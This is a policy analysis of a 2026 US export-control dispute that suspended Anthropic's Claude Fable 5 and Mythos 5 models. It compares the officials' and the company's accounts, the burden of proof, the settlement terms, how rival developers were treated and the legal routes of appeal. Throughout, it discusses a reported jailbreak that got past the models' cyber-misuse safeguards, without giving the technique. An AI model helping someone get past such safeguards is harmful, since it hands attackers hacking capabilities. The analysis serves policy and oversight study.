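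The two sides stayed in contact. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, Anthropic wanted to prove that it had already resolved the problem and was only fine-tuning its changes. CAISI and the NSA told the company that the changes were not good enough, and it made more. The heads of the various agencies then gradually gave their approval.

On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he credits "significant progress" in the talks. The permission also covered foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that everyone else still needed a licence. A day later, Axios reported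 that the Pentagon and the NSA had not yet approved the return of Fable 5.

Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, presumably because officials knew who would use it. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including those abroad.

### Two accounts of the same days

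Fortune (2026) reports that senior White House officials told Politico the controls were a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to work with them. Another official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic called the finding narrow and said that recalling models on such grounds would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

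| Disputed point | Officials' account | Anthropic's account | Evidence available to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to launch | Anthropic failed to "honor" the executive order | The government tested Fable 5 and approved its release | No published approval; mainly unnamed sources |
| Time to respond | Hours of talks, starting early on Friday | A first call at 1 pm, with 90 minutes to act | Unnamed sources on both sides |
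| Explanation | Anthropic dismissed a real problem | No details in the first call or the letter | The text of the letter supports Anthropic on that document |
| Willingness to act | Amodei refused | The company never refused to fix a problem | David Sacks made the officials' claim publicly; unnamed sources deny it |
| Reaching Amodei | The company said he was at a wellness retreat | There was no retreat, and executives responded within 15 minutes | Unnamed sources on both sides |
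| Seriousness | The jailbreak unlocked dangerous hacking abilities | It exposed minor flaws that other models could find | Anthropic published test results; the government published none |

The best-documented facts are the letter's contents, the shutdown and the terms of the models' return. Almost everything about the phone calls comes from anonymous sources. Sacks is an exception, but he had repeatedly clashed with Anthropic, so his account needs support from someone else.

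Some of the accounts may be compatible. More than four hours passed between the 1 pm call and the letter, so officials could truthfully say they had spent hours talking to the company before imposing controls. The gap would not explain the official's claim that the talks began early on Friday, which phone records could confirm or refute.

Amodei may also have refused to withdraw the models while remaining willing to repair them. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. Herrera and Nolan describe the government's demand as a choice between fixing the jailbreak and removing the models. Anthropic and the government later spent more than two weeks on the safeguards, so Anthropic probably could not have made a satisfactory repair within 90 minutes. If the deadline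 applied to both options, an offer to start work on a fix would still have looked like a refusal.

Anthropic's complaint about the lack of detail is justified but somewhat incomplete. After Bloomberg published the letter, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* noted that the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses without explaining which of those uses the models enabled. But Amazon had already told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and by that night Anthropic had reviewed a report it believed was behind the order. The company probably knew what had alarmed officials, though it could not be sure this was their only concern.

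In its signed statement, Anthropic claims less about permission to launch than its supporters do. It says the US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards, but not that anyone approved the release. A source close to Anthropic told Axios only that the government had not objected after several notices of the launch date. After weeks of joint testing, Anthropic could reasonably have taken silence as consent, while officials may have believed they had never given any. Fox Business reports that officials had told the company this release would be the order's first test case, but the process under the order did not yet exist.

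The two sides may have been arguing about different dangers. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. According to *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had already got into Mythos. That claim comes from one unnamed person familiar with the matter, but it fits the wording of the letter and the earlier dispute over the South Korean company.

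If that suspicion mattered, the worry was about who could use Mythos, and letting Mythos 5 return only to a list of approved American institutions would have addressed it directly. Proving the jailbreak harmless would not have been enough to end the controls, and a better classifier on Fable 5 would not have helped much.

### Severity and the burden of proof

Anthropic judged the jailbreak's severity by what it had produced, while officials seem to have judged it by what the model could do without its safeguards. One official told Axios that they did not consider other companies' models a national-security threat because none surpassed Mythos's level. The official added that any model at that level or above would have to go through the administration.

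The officials' approach makes some sense, because Anthropic's comparison with weaker models could not rule out that someone could use the jailbreak to obtain more than Amazon's researchers did. But the government has published no evidence that anyone had, and Katie Moussouris, the outside expert who read Amazon's report, thought the response was far out of proportion to it. The possibility of a worse result justified testing the jailbreak quickly, but it was a weak reason for an indefinite shutdown.

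The two sides also disagreed about who had to prove what. An administration official complained to Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and had released the model anyway. That is true, and Anthropic had said so at launch, but if it were grounds for a recall, every AI model on sale could be recalled.

Anthropic objected that nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to a harmful result. This position also has a weakness, because waiting for such a result could mean waiting until attackers had used the jailbreak. The company also had far better access than anyone else to evidence of what its model could do.

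A fairer division of the burden of proof would have officials show the developer a specific jailbreak and explain why it worries them. The developer would then have a few days to show that the jailbreak adds little to what people can already do. Anthropic could have done this, at least for the flaws in Amazon's report. It was already saying on June 12 that GPT-5.5 could match the results, and government testers could have checked that claim within days.

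### Whether the model stays up in the meantime

Once officials impose a shutdown, the developer has to pay for any delay in resolving the dispute. If the model stays up, potential victims bear the risk instead. A simple rule would be to suspend a model when:

chance that the finding is serious × harm the suspension would prevent > cost of the suspension

If a finding has a 5% chance of being serious, a suspension is justified only if the harm it would prevent in that case is more than 20 times the harm it causes. If two days of tests reduce the chance to 1%, the harm prevented would have to be more than 100 times the harm caused by continuing. A short suspension can therefore be reasonable on weak evidence, but continuing it requires stronger evidence as reassuring results come in. Nobody has published estimates for Fable 5, so we cannot tell whether the first few days met this standard.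 The remaining two weeks are harder to defend unless the government's tests found something it has not disclosed.

The suspension harmed many people who had no part in the dispute. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Spencer Fane, notes that business customers received no notice and had no say in the decision. Their contracts often provide for brief outages or permanent withdrawal, but an 18-day suspension is neither.

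A partial restriction might have reduced the risk without disrupting most customers. Fable 5 already passed blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8, so Anthropic might have been able to send all security-related requests there for a few days and leave Fable 5 available for everything else. This would have inconvenienced defenders and done nothing about the suspected Chinese access to Mythos. Neither side is known to have suggested it.

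Officials also disagreed with Anthropic about how a company should respond to a warning. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it. Another source suggested that a change of attitude might be enough if perfect safeguards were impossible.

Cooperation is relevant because officials depend on the developer to repair a model. A company that ignores a credible warning deserves closer attention. But a company's politeness doesn't show whether its model is safe or whether it is right about the dispute. According to Axios, officials were also annoyed that Anthropic had published a post dismissing Amazon's report and had consulted an outside expert whom they considered politically hostile. Penalising that kind of disagreement would discourage developers from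 seeking independent opinions that could help settle a dispute.

### Whether officials consulted the technical agencies

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says it had a peripheral role in the decision. The article attributes the outcome to a struggle for influence among political advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, says Commerce acted before the executive order's classified testing process could have begun.

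The government's fullest reply came in July, when members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision and said this type of letter did not require such a review.

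Critics who say that nobody consulted CAISI therefore go too far. Transformer itself says that the centre's head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities, and that his staff seem to have tested it days before the shutdown. But a general test of Fable 5 is different from a test of Amazon's jailbreak. Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday and the government called Anthropic by 1 pm on Friday, so testers had about a day at most to reproduce the finding, compare it with other models and report back. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it saw the issue needed attention, but did not say whether it ran them before the letter.

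The technical agencies had more influence over the models' return. The same official said CAISI and the NSA rejected Anthropic's first set of changes. Yet Anthropic says CAISI praised both the old and new safeguards. These statements could both be true if the safeguards were strong overall but still let Amazon's technique through. The public can't check this because CAISI has not published its results.

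A proper comparison before the letter might have taken only a few more days, and would have given officials results to show Congress. Kessler's testimony shows that the government says it made a technical judgement, but not what the judgement was or who made it.

### The terms of the return

Lutnick's letter of June 30 lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. In its announcement the same day, Anthropic gave more detail of what it had done or promised:

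- **A new safeguard.** Anthropic added a classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report.
- **Earlier access.** For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, government testers will receive both the model and its safeguards before a broad release, with Anthropic staff to help them.
- **Information about misuse.** The company will notify officials of significant jailbreaks, let them test the repairs and show them its reports on attackers before publication.
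- **Research and standards.** Anthropic will set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and help to develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic also promised round-the-clock monitoring of the channels through which people report major jailbreaks. That could help a future dispute start with a technical report instead of a call between a chief executive and a cabinet member. Some of its other commitments were not new, since it had worked with government testers for nearly two years.

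The promise of earlier access has its own review trigger: a significant advance in any ability relevant to national security, not just hacking. But Anthropic has not defined "significant", and it apparently makes the first judgement about which of its models qualify. If officials disagreed, they would again be arguing about a single model, perhaps days before its launch.

The terms suit the government reasonably well. It got the specific jailbreak fixed and a promise of earlier warning, without having to prove that the jailbreak was dangerous. Anthropic got its models back and did not accept that it had been wrong to release them.

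### What the settlement left undecided

The government has published no finding on how serious the jailbreak was. Lutnick's decision to lift the controls shows that he was satisfied with the safeguards by June 30, but it doesn't show whether weaknesses in the original safeguards justified a shutdown. Anthropic still maintains that the technique exposed only routine defensive work. Its new classifier doesn't prove that the jailbreak was serious, because a company under export controls has strong reason to fix even a trivial problem.

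The settlement also sets no test for deciding future disputes. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The letter does not define either condition, so a new jailbreak might count as a change of circumstances. It also does not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal, and the detailed terms of the commitments remain secret.

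Four House members from both parties had asked for a clearer standard while the models were still offline. In a letter dated June 18, they sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether other models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to respond, what would lead the department to lift the controls, and who would decide. Kessler's later testimony addressed only a small part of what they had asked.

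Better records would have prevented much of the argument. Officials could have told Anthropic in writing before June 9 whether they objected to the launch. On June 12, they could have sent a short description of the jailbreak, the reason for their concern, the action they wanted and the deadline. CAISI could have published its conclusion afterwards. These records would have shown whether Anthropic refused to repair its model or only refused to withdraw it, even if the two sides still disagreed about the risk.

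The government could adopt Anthropic's jailbreak scale, or write its own, to help judge severity. A scale would not set how long a developer has to respond or whether the model stays available meanwhile. Rules on both would matter most in an urgent case, when officials and the developer have the least time to negotiate them.

Kessler told the committee that he expected more rules on releases. He also said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the process in the executive order. That gives developers a strong reason to accept an officially voluntary review, particularly if they remember how little time Anthropic had.

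### Relations after July

By early September, the government's tone had changed. Asked whether he trusted Amodei, Lutnick answered, "We trust Anthropic", and said the company had done what the government asked, according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). Tom Brown, a co-founder with a technical background, had taken a larger role in dealing with the White House. Lutnick had addressed the June 26 and June 30 letters to Brown instead of Amodei, and in September he introduced Brown to G20 ministers.

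The Pentagon dispute, however, continued in court, where a federal judge struck down the supply-chain label in August, ruling that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. The ruling concerned the Pentagon's treatment of a supplier, so it did not decide whether Commerce had been right to stop the release of Fable 5. Anthropic was still contesting a similar designation under another law.

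Disagreements over access also arose outside the United States. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving UK AISI access. The British institute had no export controls it could use to delay the launch, and it could examine an American company's unreleased model only if the company, and in practice perhaps the US government, allowed it.

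## Whether rival developers are treated alike

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale while Claude Fable 5 was offline in June, although Anthropic said GPT-5.5 could do everything the reported jailbreak had got Fable 5 to do. Two weeks into the dispute, officials asked OpenAI to hold back a newer model but did not order it to. Critics suspect favouritism, while officials say they acted on differences between the models.

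### What equal treatment would require

Officials treat two developers alike if swapping the names on their models would not change the answer. For a review of AI models, that means four things:

- Both models attempt the same tests, with the same tools, budget and number of attempts.
- Testers switch the safeguards off for both models, or leave them on for both.
- Officials compare both with the models that were available on the same date.
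- The same result has the same consequence, such as a normal launch, a limited one or a suspension.

It can still be fair to treat a later model differently. Suppose officials limit any model that scores at least 15 points above the best one on public sale. In June, a model that scores 60 faces limits because the best public model scores 40. In September, a rival's model also scores 60 but launches freely because the June model is now on sale. Officials applied the same rule to both, and software makers had three months to repair flaws. A later model could also face stricter limits if a better test showed that officials had underestimated such models.

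This rule still burdens whichever company launches first and rewards a rival for waiting. Officials could reduce the problem by using the same baseline for models that launch within 30 days of each other. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9 and OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on June 26, so officials would have compared both with the models on sale on June 8.

### GPT-5.5 and Fable 5

GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 were both on sale when officials acted. How they compare depends mainly on whether Fable 5's safeguards are counted. Without cyber safeguards, Fable 5's underlying model scored 78% on ExploitBench in Anthropic's run, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 in CAISI's. The two runs seem roughly comparable, since Claude Opus 4.8 scored 40% in one and 38.1% in the other. With its safeguards on, Fable 5 handed nearly all of these tasks to Opus 4.8, which scored about the same as GPT-5.5.

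Officials can therefore defend treating the developers differently if they were judging what each model could do without safeguards. One official took roughly that position, telling Axios that no rival model surpassed Mythos's level.

The defence is much weaker if the government acted because of the jailbreak. In Anthropic's tests, GPT-5.5 found the same flaws, and UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in April, though OpenAI may have fixed it by June. Equal treatment would have meant trying Amazon's technique on every leading model before acting against one of them. The government has not said whether it did this.

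Amazon had a possible conflict of interest. It is a major investor in Anthropic and sells Claude through its cloud business, but it also builds competing models. It stood to lose from Anthropic's troubles as an investor and to gain as a competitor, so its motive can't be inferred from its interests alone. Its chief executive told officials that he was worried about all the leading models, and there is no public evidence that Amazon meant to harm Anthropic. Rivals are often well placed to find weaknesses, so officials should consider their reports, but they should also reproduce the findings themselves and test the rivals' own models in the same way.

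### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before the preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company knew it might have to stagger the launch, but did not expect officials to approve customers one by one.

Two White House offices, one responsible for cyber policy and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. On June 24, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

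A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's results partly support the comparison. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), Sol, the most powerful of the three versions, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third of the output tokens. But Sol did not build a complete attack on Chromium or Firefox by itself.

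The limits also covered the two cheaper versions, Terra and Luna. OpenAI describes Terra's performance as competitive with GPT-5.5, which anyone could already use. If the two models are also similar in hacking skill, restricting Terra did little for security.

About 20 companies received access on June 26. OpenAI said publicly that it had told the government about their participation. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) quotes a memo to staff in which Altman described more government control, with officials "approving access customer by customer". The government's later index of withheld records fits the memo better than the public statement, since it describes messages about partners whom officials had cleared.

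OpenAI complied but objected that this kind of process kept its best tools from users and defenders. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. All three versions went on general sale on July 9. Altman said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but gave no details (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*).

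Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported a "green light" for the launch, but a White House official disputed the term. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that companies alone decide the timing and scope of their releases. The official described the executive order accurately. But Commerce had forced a rival's models offline less than two weeks before the request, so OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing would hurt the company.

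OpenAI had the milder experience overall. Its limited preview lasted 13 days, while Anthropic was under export controls for 18, and OpenAI never had to withdraw a product from paying customers. But on the day OpenAI's preview began with about 20 companies, Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5. Fable 5 also became available to the public again eight days before GPT-5.6's public release.

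### Google, Meta, xAI and later models

The table shows what the public knows about how officials handled each model.

| Model | What officials asked for | Who asked | How long | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | No known limit | – | – | No rival model surpassed Mythos's level, according to one official |
| Claude Fable 5 | A licence for any foreign user, which led to a worldwide shutdown | Commerce Department | June 12–30 | Possible military-intelligence use by countries of concern |
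| Claude Mythos 5 | The same licence, with an exception from June 26 for more than 100 US institutions | Commerce Department | June 12–30 | Same as Fable 5 |
| GPT-5.6 | A preview for about 20 approved companies | Two White House offices | June 26 – July 9 | Security concerns about "Mythos-like" ability |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Google gave early access; any request is not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
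| Other Google models, Meta and xAI | No known limit | – | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude models from July onwards | No known limit on public launch | Not public | Not public | Not public |

Google and xAI agreed in May to let CAISI test their models. Meta was not part of that announcement, but it attended the White House briefing on the framework in August. Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro arrived later than planned, but PYMNTS's *Google Gemini Launch Delayed as Tech Falls Short of Internal Goals* attributes the delay to Google's own standards. No limits on these three companies are known, which could mean that none of their models reached Mythos's level or that any negotiations stayed private.

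By mid-July, officials were treating Anthropic and OpenAI more alike. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, cites a CNBC report that both companies now needed government approval for the partners in their cyber programmes. The White House called participation voluntary.

Little is publicly known about what came next. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cyber risk, and officials limited its launch. It rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the level above, and released it for sale in September without any publicly known limit. Officials may have reviewed Astra privately under the finished framework and found its safeguards good enough. They were still messaging companies about approved partners on September 17, but people outside the process can't tell which models those messages concerned.

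### Open-weight models

American open-weight models are outside the federal review for now. *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as closed-source and includes a statement that nothing in it restricts open models after release. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies they might add open models later.

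The White House has not explained the exemption. Tech Brew suggests two likely reasons. Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so reviewing them would achieve little. The administration also wants American open models to compete with Chinese ones, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has said it is looking for ways to promote them. Mitchell notes that Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, a leading American developer of open models, met President Trump and two cabinet secretaries a week before the briefing. There is no public evidence that Huang secured the exemption, though the timing may raise suspicions.

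Competition is the better of the two reasons. Chinese developers have no reason to seek Washington's goodwill, so a voluntary American review wouldn't cover them. If only American open models had to wait, customers might adopt Chinese ones in the meantime.

A review also serves to warn defenders, which the argument about safeguards leaves out. That warning matters more for an open-weight model, because attackers can remove its safeguards the day it is released. Anthropic shut down Fable 5 within hours of the government's order, but the developer of an open-weight model could not obey such an order after releasing the weights.

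UK AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trail the closed leaders by 4 to 7 months in hacking ability. With that lag, an open-weight model as good as GPT-5.6 Sol would appear between November 2026 and February 2027. An American company could release it without any federal check, although officials had restricted Sol for 13 days. Defenders would have had months to use Sol by then, which lowers the added risk. But the open-weight model would soon lack the filters and monitoring that Sol has.

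Officials could answer most of the competition argument by reviewing an open-weight model only if it appears to beat every open-weight model already available, including Chinese ones. An American company whose model only matched China's Kimi K3 could then release it without review. A company whose model went well beyond Kimi K3 would have to wait, which seems reasonable because an open-weight release can't be undone.

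The government can test Chinese models after release, as CAISI did with Kimi K3, and restrict their use in the United States. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) lists measures the administration has considered, including a licence requirement and a rule making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches. These measures could protect American customers from weaknesses in the models, but they would do little against a foreign hacker who had already downloaded one.

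Not all American open-weight developers welcome the exemption. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some think customers might prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Companies were also unsure whether they could submit an open model voluntarily. Officials could fix that by allowing them to do so.

### Who saw the framework first

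The White House briefed selected companies on the framework on August 4. Fortune (2026) names Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, along with some smaller firms. Stan reports that smaller and open-source developers were largely absent. Both accounts can be right if only a few small companies were invited. *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release* (Schwartz and Palazzolo) lists the start-up Reflection AI alongside OpenAI and Anthropic at an earlier briefing on the planned order.

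A large developer that knows the framework can plan for the disruption of a review, while a small one might learn of it only after promising customers a launch date. Axios' sources said that during the 30 days of review, models would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs and limits on employees' access. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own. If so, a company that relies on its new model to write code could lose much of that help for a month.

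Axios also reported that many companies with less advanced models would probably fall outside the framework. The unequal access matters little to them today, but it matters more to a company that is about to catch up with the leaders and whose rivals already know the rules.

National security may justify keeping sensitive parts of the framework from everyone, but it doesn't justify showing the terms of access to some companies and not to their competitors.

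### Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon

Critics who suspect retaliation point to Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but on February 26 Anthropic refused to drop its contractual bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk" on March 3, and the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) calls this the first such designation of an American company.

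The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with different results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled one designation unlawful. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her finding that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

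On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk. The ruling left in place the restrictions on using Claude in the Pentagon's systems and in contractors' work for the Pentagon. Anthropic said it was considering further review, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

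Neither ruling settles why Commerce acted against Fable 5 in June. Lin found that the Pentagon had retaliated, and a White House official has said the two disputes were unrelated. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that in late April the White House was drafting guidance to let other agencies use new Anthropic models despite the label. That is hard to reconcile with a government-wide campaign against the company.

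But officials waited for approval from the Pentagon, and from the NSA, which is part of it, before Fable 5 could return. The NSA's director also sets the threshold for covered frontier models. The Pentagon therefore helps to judge Anthropic's products while fighting the company in court, a conflict that Anthropic's rivals do not face. Even if everyone involved acts in good faith, a body outside the Pentagon should check those decisions.

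### Capability, cooperation, improvisation or favour

Differences in capability explain fairly well which models faced limits in June. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were well ahead of GPT-5.5 without safeguards, and GPT-5.6 Sol roughly matched Mythos Preview. Capability does not explain why Anthropic received an order while OpenAI received a request, or why officials held back Terra.

OpenAI's cooperation may partly explain why it received a request while Anthropic received an order. OpenAI was working with officials on its launch before Anthropic's models went offline, and it accepted limits it disliked. However, Anthropic had also let government testers examine Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI agreed to the limits knowing what had happened to Anthropic. If so, OpenAI's cooperation was partly a result of the unequal treatment and can't fully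 justify it.

Improvisation probably explains more of the difference in treatment, since officials in June had no agreed test, threshold or timetable. Fable 5 was already on sale when Amazon's warning arrived, so a limited launch was no longer possible. Two days before the GPT-5.6 preview, Lutnick was asking whether every agency had approved the model. Officials had an obvious reason to intervene earlier this time, having just been through the Fable 5 dispute. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) quotes Paul Lekas, of a software trade group, warning against a "one-off license process". It also reports that companies were afraid to press for answers in case they became the next target.

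Officials also held back Anthropic's main rival in the GPT-5.6 case, which counts against the simplest theory of favouritism. The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have acted similarly against Anthropic, but argues that this one's history of retaliation leaves little reason to trust it. Lin's ruling makes that distrust more reasonable, though it is not evidence about the decision in June. Most of the differences in treatment seem to come from the models' capabilities and officials' improvisation. Hostility towards Anthropic may still have made officials quicker to issue an order instead of a request.

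### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most useful evidence would be the scores of GPT-5.5, Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the same version of the government's cyber test, with the date of each decision. If officials imposed limits whenever a model was well ahead of what the public could already use, capability would be a good explanation for the different treatment. If Astra was further ahead than GPT-5.6 Sol and faced no limits, officials would need another reason, such as better safeguards.

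Messages from before June 9 could show whether officials asked Anthropic for a limited launch. If they asked and Anthropic refused, cooperation would explain much of the difference in treatment. If they never asked, it would be more likely that officials were improvising. Messages that raised the Pentagon dispute as a reason for the controls would be strong evidence of retaliation.

Later decisions will also help reveal any bias, but only once there are enough of them. Suppose officials review 12 equally capable models, six from Anthropic and six from OpenAI, and limit two. If the developer's identity makes no difference, there is a 23% chance that both are Anthropic's. If officials limit four, the chance that all four are Anthropic's is only 3%. In June, officials actually limited models from both companies, so that record alone is weak evidence for or against bias.

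Any such comparison depends on testers both sides trust. CAISI would be the natural choice, but in November PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that the body, by then renamed CAISSI, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If political officials can influence the tests, even identical scores would not prove equal treatment.

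## What legal force a review has, and how a developer could appeal

Executive Order 14409 gives developers no way to appeal if they think officials have misjudged their model or treated a rival better. Under Section 5, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer can't sue for breach of the order if the NSA wrongly labels its model or takes months to answer.

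The order doesn't force a developer to do anything. But its disclaimer of licensing applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves every power agencies have under other laws. Officials can therefore offer a voluntary review and, if the developer refuses, turn to a law the developer must obey. In June 2026 they used export controls.

### How a letter can restrict one product

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government restrict exports for reasons of national security and foreign policy. The Commerce Department publishes the rules under it, most of which cover types of product. A few also let Commerce require a single company, by letter, to get a licence for a particular product because a foreign weapons programme, army or military-intelligence service might obtain it. Trade lawyers call these "is informed" letters. Commerce does not have to invite comments or show the company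 its evidence. It can give the notice by telephone if it confirms it in writing within two working days.

In August 2022, Commerce used such a letter to stop Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China without a licence, six weeks before it published general rules.

This law is harder to apply to an AI model that runs on its developer's servers than to a chip. Exporting usually means sending an item abroad, or releasing technology or source code to a foreign national. Someone who uses Claude from another country receives its answers, not its parameters. The Commerce Department advised cloud companies years ago that letting a foreign customer run software remotely is not in itself an export of the software, and Anthropic could have relied on that advice. The government's best answer is that the rules also restrict the services Americans can provide to foreign military-intelligence bodies,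 even if no product leaves the country.

Anthropic could also have argued that the letter was too broad. The military-intelligence rules concern a short list of countries, including China and Russia, but the June letter required a licence for every foreign national, even in allied countries. Commerce could reply that a developer can't keep Chinese intelligence officers out if it doesn't know who its users are. That reply would be weaker against a company that checks its customers' identities. Such a company could also have kept serving Americans, because export law gives Commerce no general power over domestic use.

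The export rules also exclude most software that developers have already published, so a letter would have little effect on an open-weight model after its release.

### How far courts can review the letter

Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court overturn a decision that is arbitrary or poorly reasoned, but Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 export law from that Act. A developer could still argue that a letter violates the Constitution or that Commerce has plainly exceeded its powers.

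In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile maker argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers by putting the company on a trade blacklist. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing. It required the company to show that the department had violated a clear and mandatory limit in the law, which is difficult when the law gives officials broad discretion over national security.

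A company can also ask the head of Commerce's export-control bureau to reconsider, usually within 45 days. The restriction stays in force during the appeal unless he suspends it. If Anthropic had appealed in June, it would have been asking the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, to overturn a letter from his boss.

A constitutional claim is more likely to succeed if the company has evidence that officials acted for an improper reason. Judge Rita Lin's ruling against one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic shows that courts sometimes reject a national-security explanation. But litigation can take longer than negotiation, so even a company with a good case may prefer to settle. Lin issued her preliminary order on March 26, about a month after the Pentagon announced the designation, and her final ruling in August. Anthropic got Fable 5 and Mythos 5 back in 18 days by negotiating with Commerce.

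### The "de facto licensing" argument

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, argued that the executive order had created a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". In Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6, he complained that nobody, not even the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. Ball has since joined OpenAI, as he announced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, so he now has a direct interest in the question.

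Adam Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, makes a similar case. He accepts that no single step created a licensing system but argues that together the steps did.

The argument depends on what a developer expects to happen if it refuses a review. Suppose it thinks refusal has a one-in-four chance of leading to a ban that keeps its model off the market for 120 days. The expected delay is then 30 days, the same as the longest review under the order. If the developer also wants to avoid a public fight, it will accept the review even though it thinks a ban is unlikely.

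The best reply is that a licensing system requires approval for every release, and officials have not claimed that power. They have used export controls against one company's models, under a law that predates the order. GPT-6 Astra and several later Claude models went on sale with no publicly known limits. Many voluntary arrangements also have a compulsory power behind them. Most American drug recalls are voluntary, for example, but manufacturers know that the regulator can go to court if they refuse.

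A drug company can read the standards its product must meet, and the regulator has to defend a seizure before a judge. AI developers face similar pressure but have no public standard to follow and no useful way to appeal.

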